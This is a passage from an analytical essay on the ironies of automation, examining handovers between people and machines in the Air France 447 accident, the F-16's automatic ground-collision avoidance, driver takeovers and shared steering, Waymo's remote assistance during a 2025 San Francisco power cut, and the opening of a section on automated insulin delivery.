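The alternate law also removed a cue. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot holding altitude has to pull the stick further back as the speed falls, and can feel the stall coming. In the A330's alternate law, the pilot could hold altitude as the speed fell without moving the stick. The BEA thought this might have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the stall.

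### How well the accident fits Bainbridge

The accident best supports her claim about the hardest moments. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Messages kept replacing one another on the fault display. They listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but none identified the airspeed as the problem. The crew had to fly, diagnose and read at the same time.

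Some of the instruments also made matters worse. The flight director disappeared and came back several times. Before the continuous stall warning, it indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and the BEA considered it likely that the pilot tried to follow it. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back, so the right action appeared to cause the stall. Bainbridge had asked for automation that fails obviously, but this failure set off warnings and was still hard to understand.

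The captain's return supports what she wrote about building up a picture. He hadn't seen the climb, and he came back to an aircraft that was falling fast but still close to its cruising height. To understand what had happened, he would have had to question the co-pilots about events they didn't understand themselves. The investigators concluded that this made a diagnosis very difficult. He is an extreme example of the problem because he had been resting rather than monitoring.

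The evidence that the pilots' skills had decayed is less clear. The flying pilot had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, and crews fly by hand mostly around takeoff and landing. But what he mainly lacked was a skill he had probably never learned, and so could not have lost. The co-pilots had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected. The BEA pointed out that crews had no opportunity to fly by hand at high altitude, and that training didn't make up for this. Automation does explain why they had no chance to learn.

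More training alone may not be enough. Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, one four months before the accident and the other six, but on the night they didn't connect the failure with that exercise. The BEA blamed this partly on the training, which followed a familiar script, showed the failure in a simpler form and left out the shock of a real one.

The accident gives little support to Bainbridge's point about how hard it is to notice a slow drift on a quiet display. The autopilot detected the fault and disconnected at once, and the crew noticed the loss of speed information within 11 seconds. Monitoring failed later, when neither pilot kept track of the nose angle and the pilot not flying didn't make sure that his instructions to descend had worked.

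The BEA's findings suggest that the problem went beyond these two pilots. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, and the BEA found that other crews might well react to the first brief warning as this one did. The earlier incidents stayed harmless as long as speed, nose angle and thrust stayed about right. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the stated causes, which include both the inconsistent speeds and "inappropriate control inputs". Aircraft safety depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise an approaching stall within seconds and remember the response after meeting one only a few times in their careers. Bainbridge had criticised that assumption in 1983.

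### Does flying by hand keep the skill?

Experiments since then suggest that Bainbridge was right that skills decay, but that thinking skills decay more than handling skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they used. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

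Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found a clearer loss of handling skill. They had 126 airline captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets fly an instrument approach by hand, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who fly far fewer approaches, strayed further than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

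The two results are compatible, because a pilot can lose precision and still fly acceptably. But neither experiment assigned some pilots to regular hand flying and others to none. Long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in more than how much they practice, so comparing them can't show exactly how much skill an extra hour a month would preserve. The comparison does suggest that Bainbridge's proposal of regular hands-on control is worthwhile for precise handling.

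Practising hand-flown approaches would probably have done less for the crew of Air France 447. Those approaches teach a pilot to follow a path at low altitude with reliable airspeed readings. This crew needed to recognise an unfamiliar failure and to know that climbing at 35,000 feet would quickly use up their speed. To prepare pilots for that, practice has to include diagnosing the failure as well as flying the aircraft.

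### A computer that takes over from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented in cloud, concentrate too hard on a target or lose consciousness in a tight turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, developed by Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA, takes control at the last moment and flies the aircraft away from the ground. It has been in service on F-16s since 2014.

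Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes how the automatic ground-collision avoidance system determines when to act. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now, with a short delay, then a roll to wings level, a pull of 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. It also scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a side view of the ground. The computer flies the recovery when the predicted path would only just clear the terrain, after allowing for errors in the aircraft's position, the map and the prediction.

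A short calculation shows why the system doesn't simply warn the pilot. With wings level and constant speed, the height lost in pulling out of a dive is

height lost = (V² / g) · ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, n the pull as a multiple of g, and γ the dive angle. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull takes about 450 metres. Every second of delay costs another 177 metres. A warning that gives the pilot three seconds to notice, decide and pull therefore has to sound about 530 metres higher, more than doubling the height needed. Pilots who fly low on purpose would hear such a warning all the time and learn to ignore it. An unconscious pilot wouldn't respond however early it came.

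An intermediate design lets the pilot press a button to make the computer fly the recovery. This helps pilots who know they are disoriented, but it can't help those who feel certain they are flying level, who are often in the most danger.

### Waiting until the pilot would have acted

The designers ranked three aims: do no harm, don't impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also gives preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and if it kept interrupting them, they would do so and lose its protection.

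To find out when a recovery would annoy a pilot, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), these tests defined a "nuisance budget", the interval in which the computer has to act. It starts when a recovery would no longer feel premature and ends when even the hardest pull would only just clear the ground.

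Earlier designs had used height above the ground as the measure. Time works better because it takes account of speed and dive angle. Skoog's test plan also used time. He defined "available reaction time" as how long the recovery could be delayed and still succeed. Crews first flew each kind of run with at least 4 seconds available, then worked down through 3 and 2 seconds to no less than 1.5, stopping sooner if they reached the limit of their comfort.

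Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates most of its fighters, counts 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes the last flight, which crossed the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada at low level to look for unwanted recoveries. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers later adjusted the predictions, altitude buffers and recoveries to reduce unwanted recoveries further. These results show that the manoeuvre works and that the designers took unwanted recoveries seriously. They don't show how often unwanted recoveries happen per flying hour in everyday service, which is what an operational pilot would most want to know.

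Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. The pilots cared most that it gave no false alarms. They also liked the recovery, which matched their training, and two arrowheads on the display that move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting. Test pilots had seen the system work many times, so ordinary squadron pilots may have started with less trust. Lyons and colleagues also warned that pilots could trust the system too much. Pilots who expect it to step in might fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads to judge how much closer to the ground they can go.

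### Who has the last word

The computer controls the aircraft only briefly. The pilot can stop the recovery at any time, as Airforce Technology reports, and gets control back once the danger has passed. By then the aircraft is climbing with its wings level, which is about the easiest state to take over in. The crew of Air France 447, by contrast, got control in turbulence, with the aircraft close to the upper limit of its flight envelope and with too little thrust.

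An override protects a healthy pilot when the computer makes a mistake, for example because of an error in its terrain map. But it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a correct recovery, because a roll to wings level can feel wrong. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, records that the early test team let pilots override the system at all times because they insisted on final authority, and that extensive testing changed this attitude. The F-16 in service still has an override. This is probably the right choice, because pilots are more likely to leave the system on if they can override it, and an unconscious pilot won't use the override.

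In the latest count, Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel, credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Galaor gave these figures at a conference that NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026 in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's page gives the same figures beside text that describes events in 2019 and 2020 as still to come, so the count is best read as a minimum that may leave out recent cases.

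The number also depends on what counts as a save. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* follows the Air Force Safety Center in adding three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three. In one disputed case over the Gulf of Mexico, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot pulled up 1,430 feet above the water. The Safety Center counted it because, without the warning, the disoriented pilot would probably have flown too low or hit the water. The automatic recoveries of unconscious pilots are much stronger evidence, because nobody on board could have pulled up. In one, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and regained consciousness when the computer was already rolling the aircraft upright.

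Other military services find the evidence convincing enough to adopt the system. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Why the machine has the easier takeover

The system avoids most of Bainbridge's ironies by reversing the roles. The pilot flies, and so stays in practice. The computer monitors, which it can do for hours without lapses, and it doesn't need practice to stay reliable. It recalculates the recovery throughout the flight, so its information is current when it has to take over. That moment is dangerous, but the recovery isn't hard to choose, because nearly every case calls for the same roll and pull.

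This last advantage matters most, and it limits the comparison. The F-16's computer needs a good estimate of its own position and a good map, and it is designed to act only if it is reasonably certain that acting won't make things worse. The A330's automation gave up control because its measurements had become unreliable. Designers give the computer the takeovers they can specify in advance and leave the rest to the person, so comparing success rates would make the computer look better than it is.

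The A330 had a similar guard. In normal law, its computers would have stopped the pilot from stalling it. But the guard and the autopilot both depended on the airspeed measurements, so ice disabled them together. The X-29's analogue backup, by contrast, had separate sensors. A machine that replaces a failed controller needs at least some information that the same fault can't corrupt.

### Training, clearer machines or no takeover

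Each reply to Bainbridge accepts part of her argument. Better training is the least disruptive reply, and the BEA's findings show that it would need to cover stalls at high altitude, unexpected warnings, and failures that vary between sessions. Surprise is hard to reproduce, though, because pilots in a simulator already know that something will go wrong. Training also becomes harder to justify to an airline as failures become rarer. Bainbridge foresaw this when she wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

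Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher who studies the performance of pilots and controllers, gives priority in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* to automation that shows its present state, its next change of state and any reason why that change might not happen. Air France 447 supports this, because a plain message that the airspeeds were unreliable, a display of the angle of attack and a stall warning that kept sounding would each have addressed a specific confusion. Where designers don't provide such systems, Barshi asks operators for good training and "proper paranoia", the constant awareness that a reliable machine may do something unexpected. This advice is less convincing, because it requires sustained vigilance, which Bainbridge had good evidence people can't provide.

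The strongest reply is to remove the takeover wherever designers can specify the response. An autopilot that loses its airspeed readings could hold a suitable nose angle and thrust, which is broadly what the pilots had to do, and display the reason. The pilots would then have minutes to find the cause instead of seconds to prevent a stall. Such a mode has to work without the failed measurements, and its designers have to make sure it doesn't act on a wrong diagnosis. It also makes the remaining takeovers rarer and more unusual, so pilots will have even less experience to draw on when they face one.

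Bainbridge's own rule about time partly answers that objection. If the automation keeps the aircraft steady while it hands over the problem, the pilots don't need the quick reactions that fade without practice. They still need to understand the aircraft, and the 747 experiment suggests that how well they do depends on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is in control.

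## Cars: the supervising driver, shared steering and the remote helper

A driver who takes over from automation on a motorway can have as little as a second to act, because traffic in the next lane may be only a metre or two away. An airliner whose autopilot disconnects at cruising height usually has miles of clear air around it. But a car can stop and wait for help, which an airliner can't. Designers have therefore given people very different roles. The driver can supervise automatic steering and speed control, turn the wheel together with a motor, or be replaced by someone in an office who answers the car's questions.

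### Which task keeps the driver's eyes on the road?

By the bandwidth argument, steering is the better task to automate first. A car drifting sideways can leave its lane within a few seconds, while a car going slightly too fast on an open road may take a minute to catch up with anything. Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, tested how automating each task affects the driver's attention.

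Forty-nine people drove the University of Leeds simulator, a Jaguar cab inside a dome that slides along rails to imitate the forces of driving. Each person drove the same 55 miles of motorway three times, and each drive took about 45 minutes at the speed limit of 70 mph. The first time, they drove by hand. The second time, 25 of them steered themselves but had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead. The other 24 had automatic steering and controlled their own speed. The third time, everyone had both systems. The experimenters told drivers that the systems were completely reliable but asked them to take the same care as on a real road. Drivers could read, eat, do puzzles, listen to the radio or watch a DVD whenever they felt comfortable.

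The DVD gave the clearest result. The table shows the average share of the journey for which it was running.

| Group | Driving by hand | One task automated | Both tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed automated first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Steering automated first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Automating speed alone made almost no difference, but when only steering was automated, drivers watched about eight minutes of DVD in a 45-minute drive. Drivers in both groups also looked at the road ahead less with each step of automation.

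The comparison between the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. A difference in DVD watching at least this large would turn up by chance about 9 percent of the time with one task automated and about 8 percent with both, and the usual standard is 5 percent. Also, 24 of the 49 drivers never switched the DVD on, so the averages combine many zeros with some long viewing times.

The third drive was identical for everyone, yet drivers who had started with automatic steering watched for nearly twice as long. They may have learned from their first system how much they could look away. Carsten and colleagues kept the order of the drives fixed to look for such carry-over effects. Because of that fixed order, growing familiarity with the simulator could explain part of the rise from one drive to the next, although a measure of drowsiness showed no consistent increase.

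They attribute the difference to preview. To steer, a driver has to read the road ahead and begin turning before a bend, and so also sees the traffic. Holding a speed on an open motorway relies mostly on feedback, so an occasional glance is enough. The simulated motorway exaggerated this contrast because there was rarely a car close ahead to follow. In dense traffic, drivers who control their own speed would have to look at the road much more.

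If the result holds, it is a problem for the nested scheme. A designer would take steering from the driver because it is a fast loop, but steering also makes the driver look where the car is going. A driver who gives it up loses practice at correcting a swerve, and may also lose the up-to-date picture of the traffic needed for the slower decisions that the scheme leaves to the driver.

### How far the car goes during a takeover

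Researchers usually measure takeover time from the warning, or from the event that requires a response, to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet.

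Drivers without time pressure are slower still. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when nothing was wrong, and the slowest took about 26 seconds. The takeover also continues after the driver's first movement. Merat and colleagues, from the same Leeds group as Carsten, found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, a little longer than the 15 to 30 seconds that Smith allowed a rocket pilot.

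| Measure | Time | Distance at 70 mph | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest average in the pooled studies | 0.7 s | 22 m | 25 m |
| Overall average | 2.7 s | 85 m | 98 m |
| Slowest average in the pooled studies | 20 s | 620 m | 715 m |
| Slowest driver without time pressure | 26 s | 800 m | 930 m |
| Steady steering again | up to 40 s | 1,250 m | 1,440 m |

Britain's Highway Code allows 75 metres for braking from 70 mph, so an average takeover followed by hard braking would need about 160 metres.

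These times assume that something prompts the driver to act. The dangerous case for a supervisor is a failure without a warning, and its outcome depends on which loop fails. The bends in the Leeds simulator were gentle, with radii of 750 or 1,000 metres. Suppose the automatic steering fails as a car enters the tighter one at 70 mph, and the car goes straight on. After t seconds its sideways error is

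error = v² · t² / (2R)

where v is the speed and R the radius of the bend. With 0.85 metres to spare on each side, as in the earlier example of a car in its lane, the car reaches the edge of the lane after 1.1 seconds. After 2.7 seconds it is almost 5 metres off course, more than the width of a lane. If the cruise control fails instead and the car simply coasts, it loses less than a tenth of its speed in the same time.

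A driver can therefore supervise speed control on an open road fairly well, but can't effectively back up a steering system that fails silently in a bend unless their hands are already on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Keeping the driver legally responsible anyway gives them responsibility in name only, which Smith's criteria rule out.

Giving drivers more warning helps more than getting them to react faster. In simulator studies, drivers who get a shorter warning respond sooner but tend to respond less well. A car can request a takeover half a minute ahead if it can predict, for example from a map, when it will no longer be able to drive itself, but usually can't if it has to detect the problem with its sensors.

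It also helps to have the human drive and the machine act as backup, as it did for the fighters with automatic ground-collision avoidance. In a simulator experiment with 91 people, those who supervised automation were more distracted and responded to fewer hazards than those who drove by hand with a machine as their backup. Among the supervisors, those who had to keep a hand on the wheel responded better than those who didn't have to.

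### Two controllers on one wheel

In shared steering, the driver steers with the computer instead of just keeping a hand on the wheel. A motor in the steering column turns the wheel towards the computer's chosen path, and the driver feels the force. The driver can agree by letting the wheel move, or disagree by holding it still or turning it the other way. Engineers call this haptic shared control because the driver and the computer communicate by touch.

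The driver's arms and the motor both behave roughly like springs, each pulling the wheel towards a preferred angle. Leaving out the force from the tyres, the wheel settles at

wheel angle = (kd · θd + km · θm) / (kd + km)

θd and θm are the driver's and the machine's target angles, and kd and km are the stiffnesses of their springs. Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees to avoid a pothole, but the computer hasn't detected it and is steering straight ahead. If the driver's arms are three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel turns 7.5 degrees. If the two are equally stiff, it turns 5 degrees. If the driver's hands are relaxed, it barely turns. The driver can still get the full 10 degrees by pushing harder, against a force that grows with the motor's stiffness and the difference between the two target angles.

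In shared steering, authority is a matter of degree, and the driver can take more of it in a fraction of a second by tightening their grip. One version, the H-mode, is named after riding a horse, which finds its own way along the path when the rein is loose and follows the rider closely when it is tight. The designer sets the motor's stiffness, which determines how hard the driver has to push to overrule the motor.

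The driver also feels the force immediately, so they learn what the automation is doing without looking at a display. A supervisor with their hands off the wheel doesn't get this feedback.

#### What shared steering gains

In *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (Griffiths and Gillespie, 2005), 11 people followed a lane in a simulator with a motorised steering wheel. The motor's help improved lane keeping by at least 30 percent and cut the need to look at the road by 29 percent. People also responded 18 milliseconds sooner to sounds in a second task, a real but tiny gain.

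The lower visual demand counts as a benefit in this experiment, but Carsten and colleagues' results give a reason to worry about it. Drivers who need to look at the road less can use the time to watch for hazards or to look at something else. Shared steering gives them less freedom to look at other things than automatic steering does, because they still have to hold the wheel.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter compared two ways of sharing the steering in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015). Their 32 participants drove with no help, with a motor that guided them continuously at either of two strengths, and with a motor that acted only when the car was more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. This last arrangement resembles the "target tube" of Johannsen and Rouse, in which the driver can wander within limits. All the versions with a motor prevented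 large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the middle, and drivers liked it better.

Near the end of each drive, the experimenters switched the motor off without warning. People who had driven with continuous guidance then steered worse for a short time, but those who had been free to steer within the tube did not.

This is probably because people adapt their gain to the machine. If a motor supplies half of the correction, they can supply the other half. When the motor stops, the loop has half its former gain until they readjust, so a crossover frequency of 2.6 rad/s would drop to 1.3. The car responds sluggishly for a while, but someone is still steering it. If fully automatic steering fails, the gain is zero until the driver takes hold of the wheel.

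#### Where driver and motor disagree

Continuous guidance also made the drivers' own steering forces more variable, which Petermeijer and colleagues interpret as conflict. For example, drivers often cut the inside of a bend slightly, while a simple guidance system follows the middle of the lane. The driver has to push against the motor throughout the bend, even though both paths are safe. Designers can reduce this conflict by fitting the computer's path to the driver's habits, or by having the motor act only when the car strays from the path by more than a set tolerance.

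A conflict in an emergency is more serious. If the driver swerves around a child whom the sensors have missed, a stiff motor reduces the swerve. If a half-asleep driver is drifting off the road, a weak motor may not be able to correct the steering. No single stiffness is right for both cases, and the computer can't always tell them apart.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2012) nevertheless argue in *Haptic Shared Control* that the driver should remain in continuous physical contact with the automation and always be able to overrule it. They reject a clean split because it leaves the driver either steering or not steering, with a sudden change between the two. Conduct-by-Wire, a research concept, takes the opposite approach. The driver chooses manoeuvres such as a lane change from an interface, and the car carries them out. This is an almost pure nested scheme, and the driver loses contact with the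 inner loops.

Steering also doesn't divide neatly into a fast loop and a slow one, because drivers anticipate bends and correct errors at the same time. When the driver and the machine share the wheel, the machine can strengthen the driver's corrections while still letting the driver steer in anticipation of bends.

This is a good argument for shared steering when the driver is awake and wants to drive. It is much weaker for someone who is tired, can't drive or would rather read, because shared steering offers no rest. The experiments were also small, took place in simulators and mostly used guidance that was given the lane's position. They show that shared steering improves lane keeping, but not that it reduces crashes.

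### What a remote helper may decide

Robotaxis take the person out of the car's fast loops completely. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked seven American companies what their remote staff do and published their replies. Alphabet's Waymo, which runs the largest service of the seven, described its arrangement in some detail.

A Waymo car does all the driving, including steering, braking and avoiding collisions, and it decides when to ask for help. Nobody watches it continuously. When the car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and the next free person with the right training answers. Some requests are simple questions, such as whether the car is clean or empty. In others, the helper suggests a path around an obstacle. The car keeps looking for its own answer meanwhile, and Waymo says the car usually finds one before the helper replies. The car can also reject the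 advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, a helper proposed a path and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that path.

A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. This team has one tool that comes close to driving. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a team member can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

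Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds between a car and the centres in the Philippines. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" in all, including the time to read the request.

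The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes the overseas delay as a safety risk. It reports one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the industry and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The concern is justified for remote driving. A delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, plus 0.3 seconds for the person, adds up to 0.8 seconds and limits the crossover frequency to at most about 1 rad/s instead of 2.6. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely, but only at up to 10 mph.

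This delay matters much less for advice. If a person needs ten seconds to understand a street scene and choose an answer, another tenth of a second each way changes very little, provided that when the answer arrives, the car checks it against what its sensors show. Waymo and its competitor Zoox both say their cars do this.

The car's check on a remote helper's advice can miss errors, though. Markey's report describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote helper had given the car incorrect information. A car can easily reject a path that would hit a cyclist, because its sensors can detect the cyclist. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it asked because it was unsure, so slow human advice is least safe when the car needs it most.

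### How many people does a fleet need?

The average number of people busy at any moment is

people = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

If each of 3,000 cars needs an answer once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests keep an average of 25 people busy. A staff of 70 can therefore answer almost every request immediately. If requests rose tenfold, answering them would take 250 people.

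The request rate and the 30 seconds per answer are assumptions, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo's other figures give an upper limit on the request rate. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. If each answer took 30 seconds and staff never paused, they could handle at most one request every 2.8 miles. The real average request rate must be lower, or cars would be waiting all the time.

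When requests arrive faster than the helpers can answer them, the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests slow to the rate of answers. Suppose all 3,000 cars need an answer after every six minutes of driving, which is roughly the tenfold surge, and can't continue without one. The 70 helpers can give 140 answers a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 21 minutes, driving for 6 of them and standing still for 15.

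Ordinary staffing of remote helpers works because separate cars usually have problems at different times. A shared cause can overload the helpers by making many cars need help at once. Putting a human driver in every car would prevent this kind of overload, because each driver would have only one car to look after, but it would be much more expensive.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could handle the dark lights by treating each junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, a precaution left over from the service's early days.

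Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Lights were out from about noon, and for several hours the cars had few problems. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions for answers. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began to park or recall its cars.

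Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car needed outside help to continue. These stops add up to at least 53 hours. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, including general congestion. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco reports. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.

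Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had needed a 30-second answer, the load formula gives 58 hours of staff time, or only about ten people working throughout the six hours before the suspension. If all 7,000 crossings had fallen within one hour, they would have occupied 58 people. Adding the 25 assumed for the rest of the fleet makes 83, which is 13 more than the 70 Waymo reported two months later.

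So more short questions probably don't explain the backlog. Each answer may have taken much longer than usual, since a dark junction full of stationary traffic is hard to judge through a car's cameras. If a third of the crossings had fallen within one hour and each had taken two minutes to approve, approving them would have taken 78 people. Waymo also matches requests to people with the right certificate, so some staff may not have been able to help. A company that plans for more requests but not for longer ones will underestimate how many staff it needs in an emergency.

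The confirmation rule also gave the helper a veto, although Waymo describes the helper as giving advice while the car stays in charge. Under the rule, the car won't cross until someone confirms, so no answer has the same result as a refusal.

Waiting kept the cars and their passengers safe but put other people at risk. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. A dispatcher who called Waymo's line for emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, a state law has required such lines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

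Some of the cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, notes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff help each car separately. Someone supervising the whole street, in a slower loop than any single car's, would be best placed to do this. Waymo's helpers, who return to a general pool after each answer, weren't supervising at that level.

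Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes its product manager as saying that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests. One person can now make a single slow decision about a district instead of approving thousands of crossings, which is a better use of the outer loop. But the remedy only covers dark traffic lights, and an earthquake or a flood would lead to other kinds of requests.

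Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available. This keeps demand for help within what the staff can handle, whatever the cause, as long as the company acts before the cars are stuck.

### Fewer crashes, and still a freeway ban

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95 percent.

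An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, found a smaller but still large advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The advantage depends on where the cars drive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles and only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco.

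This record is strong evidence that a car doesn't need a human in its fast loops. It covers the whole system, including the remote staff, so it can't show how the cars would perform without them. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without touching anything.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. In response, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" on 11 November and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 service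 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

There were no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents had led to a restriction and a nationwide pause in May, and the regulator found that the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo's corrections. The crash record doesn't settle whether the ban was reasonable. In an edition of its safety data that ran to December 2025, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which is little evidence of how they perform on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so the statistics may come from cars running different software from those now on the road.

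The freeway incidents expose a gap in remote help that more staff wouldn't close. Helpers who only respond to requests can't correct mistakes the car doesn't detect. A car that fails to recognise a closure, for example, won't request help with it. A supervising driver might see the cones, but at 70 mph the car would travel 85 metres before an average takeover was complete. Waymo has gone back to supervising drivers for now, and is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

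In 2019, Johannsen warned of hundreds of automated cars stuck in traffic jams. The power cut came close to that, with hundreds of cars stopping repeatedly because they had no answer from a remote helper. The opposite happened in the freeway incidents, where cars didn't stop when they should have. Making cars request help more often reduces the risk of that failure but increases the risk of jams. The number of helpers on duty limits how often cars can request help before waiting cars fill the streets.

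## Automated insulin delivery: what the patient's input still adds

Blood glucose usually takes more than half an hour to leave its target range after a meal, whereas a car whose steering fails in a bend can leave its lane in about a second. For decades before automation, patients controlled their glucose by hand, which didn't require fast reactions. Any argument for removing the patient from this loop, or for keeping them in it, must therefore rest on something other than speed.

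In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, while low glucose can cause confusion and unconsciousness within hours. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Doctors judge control by the time in range, which is the percentage of the day a patient spends within those limits, so one percentage point is about 14 minutes.

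An automated system measures glucose every few minutes with a sensor under the skin. An algorithm on the pump or a phone compares the reading with the target and calculates a dose. The pump delivers insulin through a small tube under the skin, partly as a steady background flow and partly as larger single doses called boluses.

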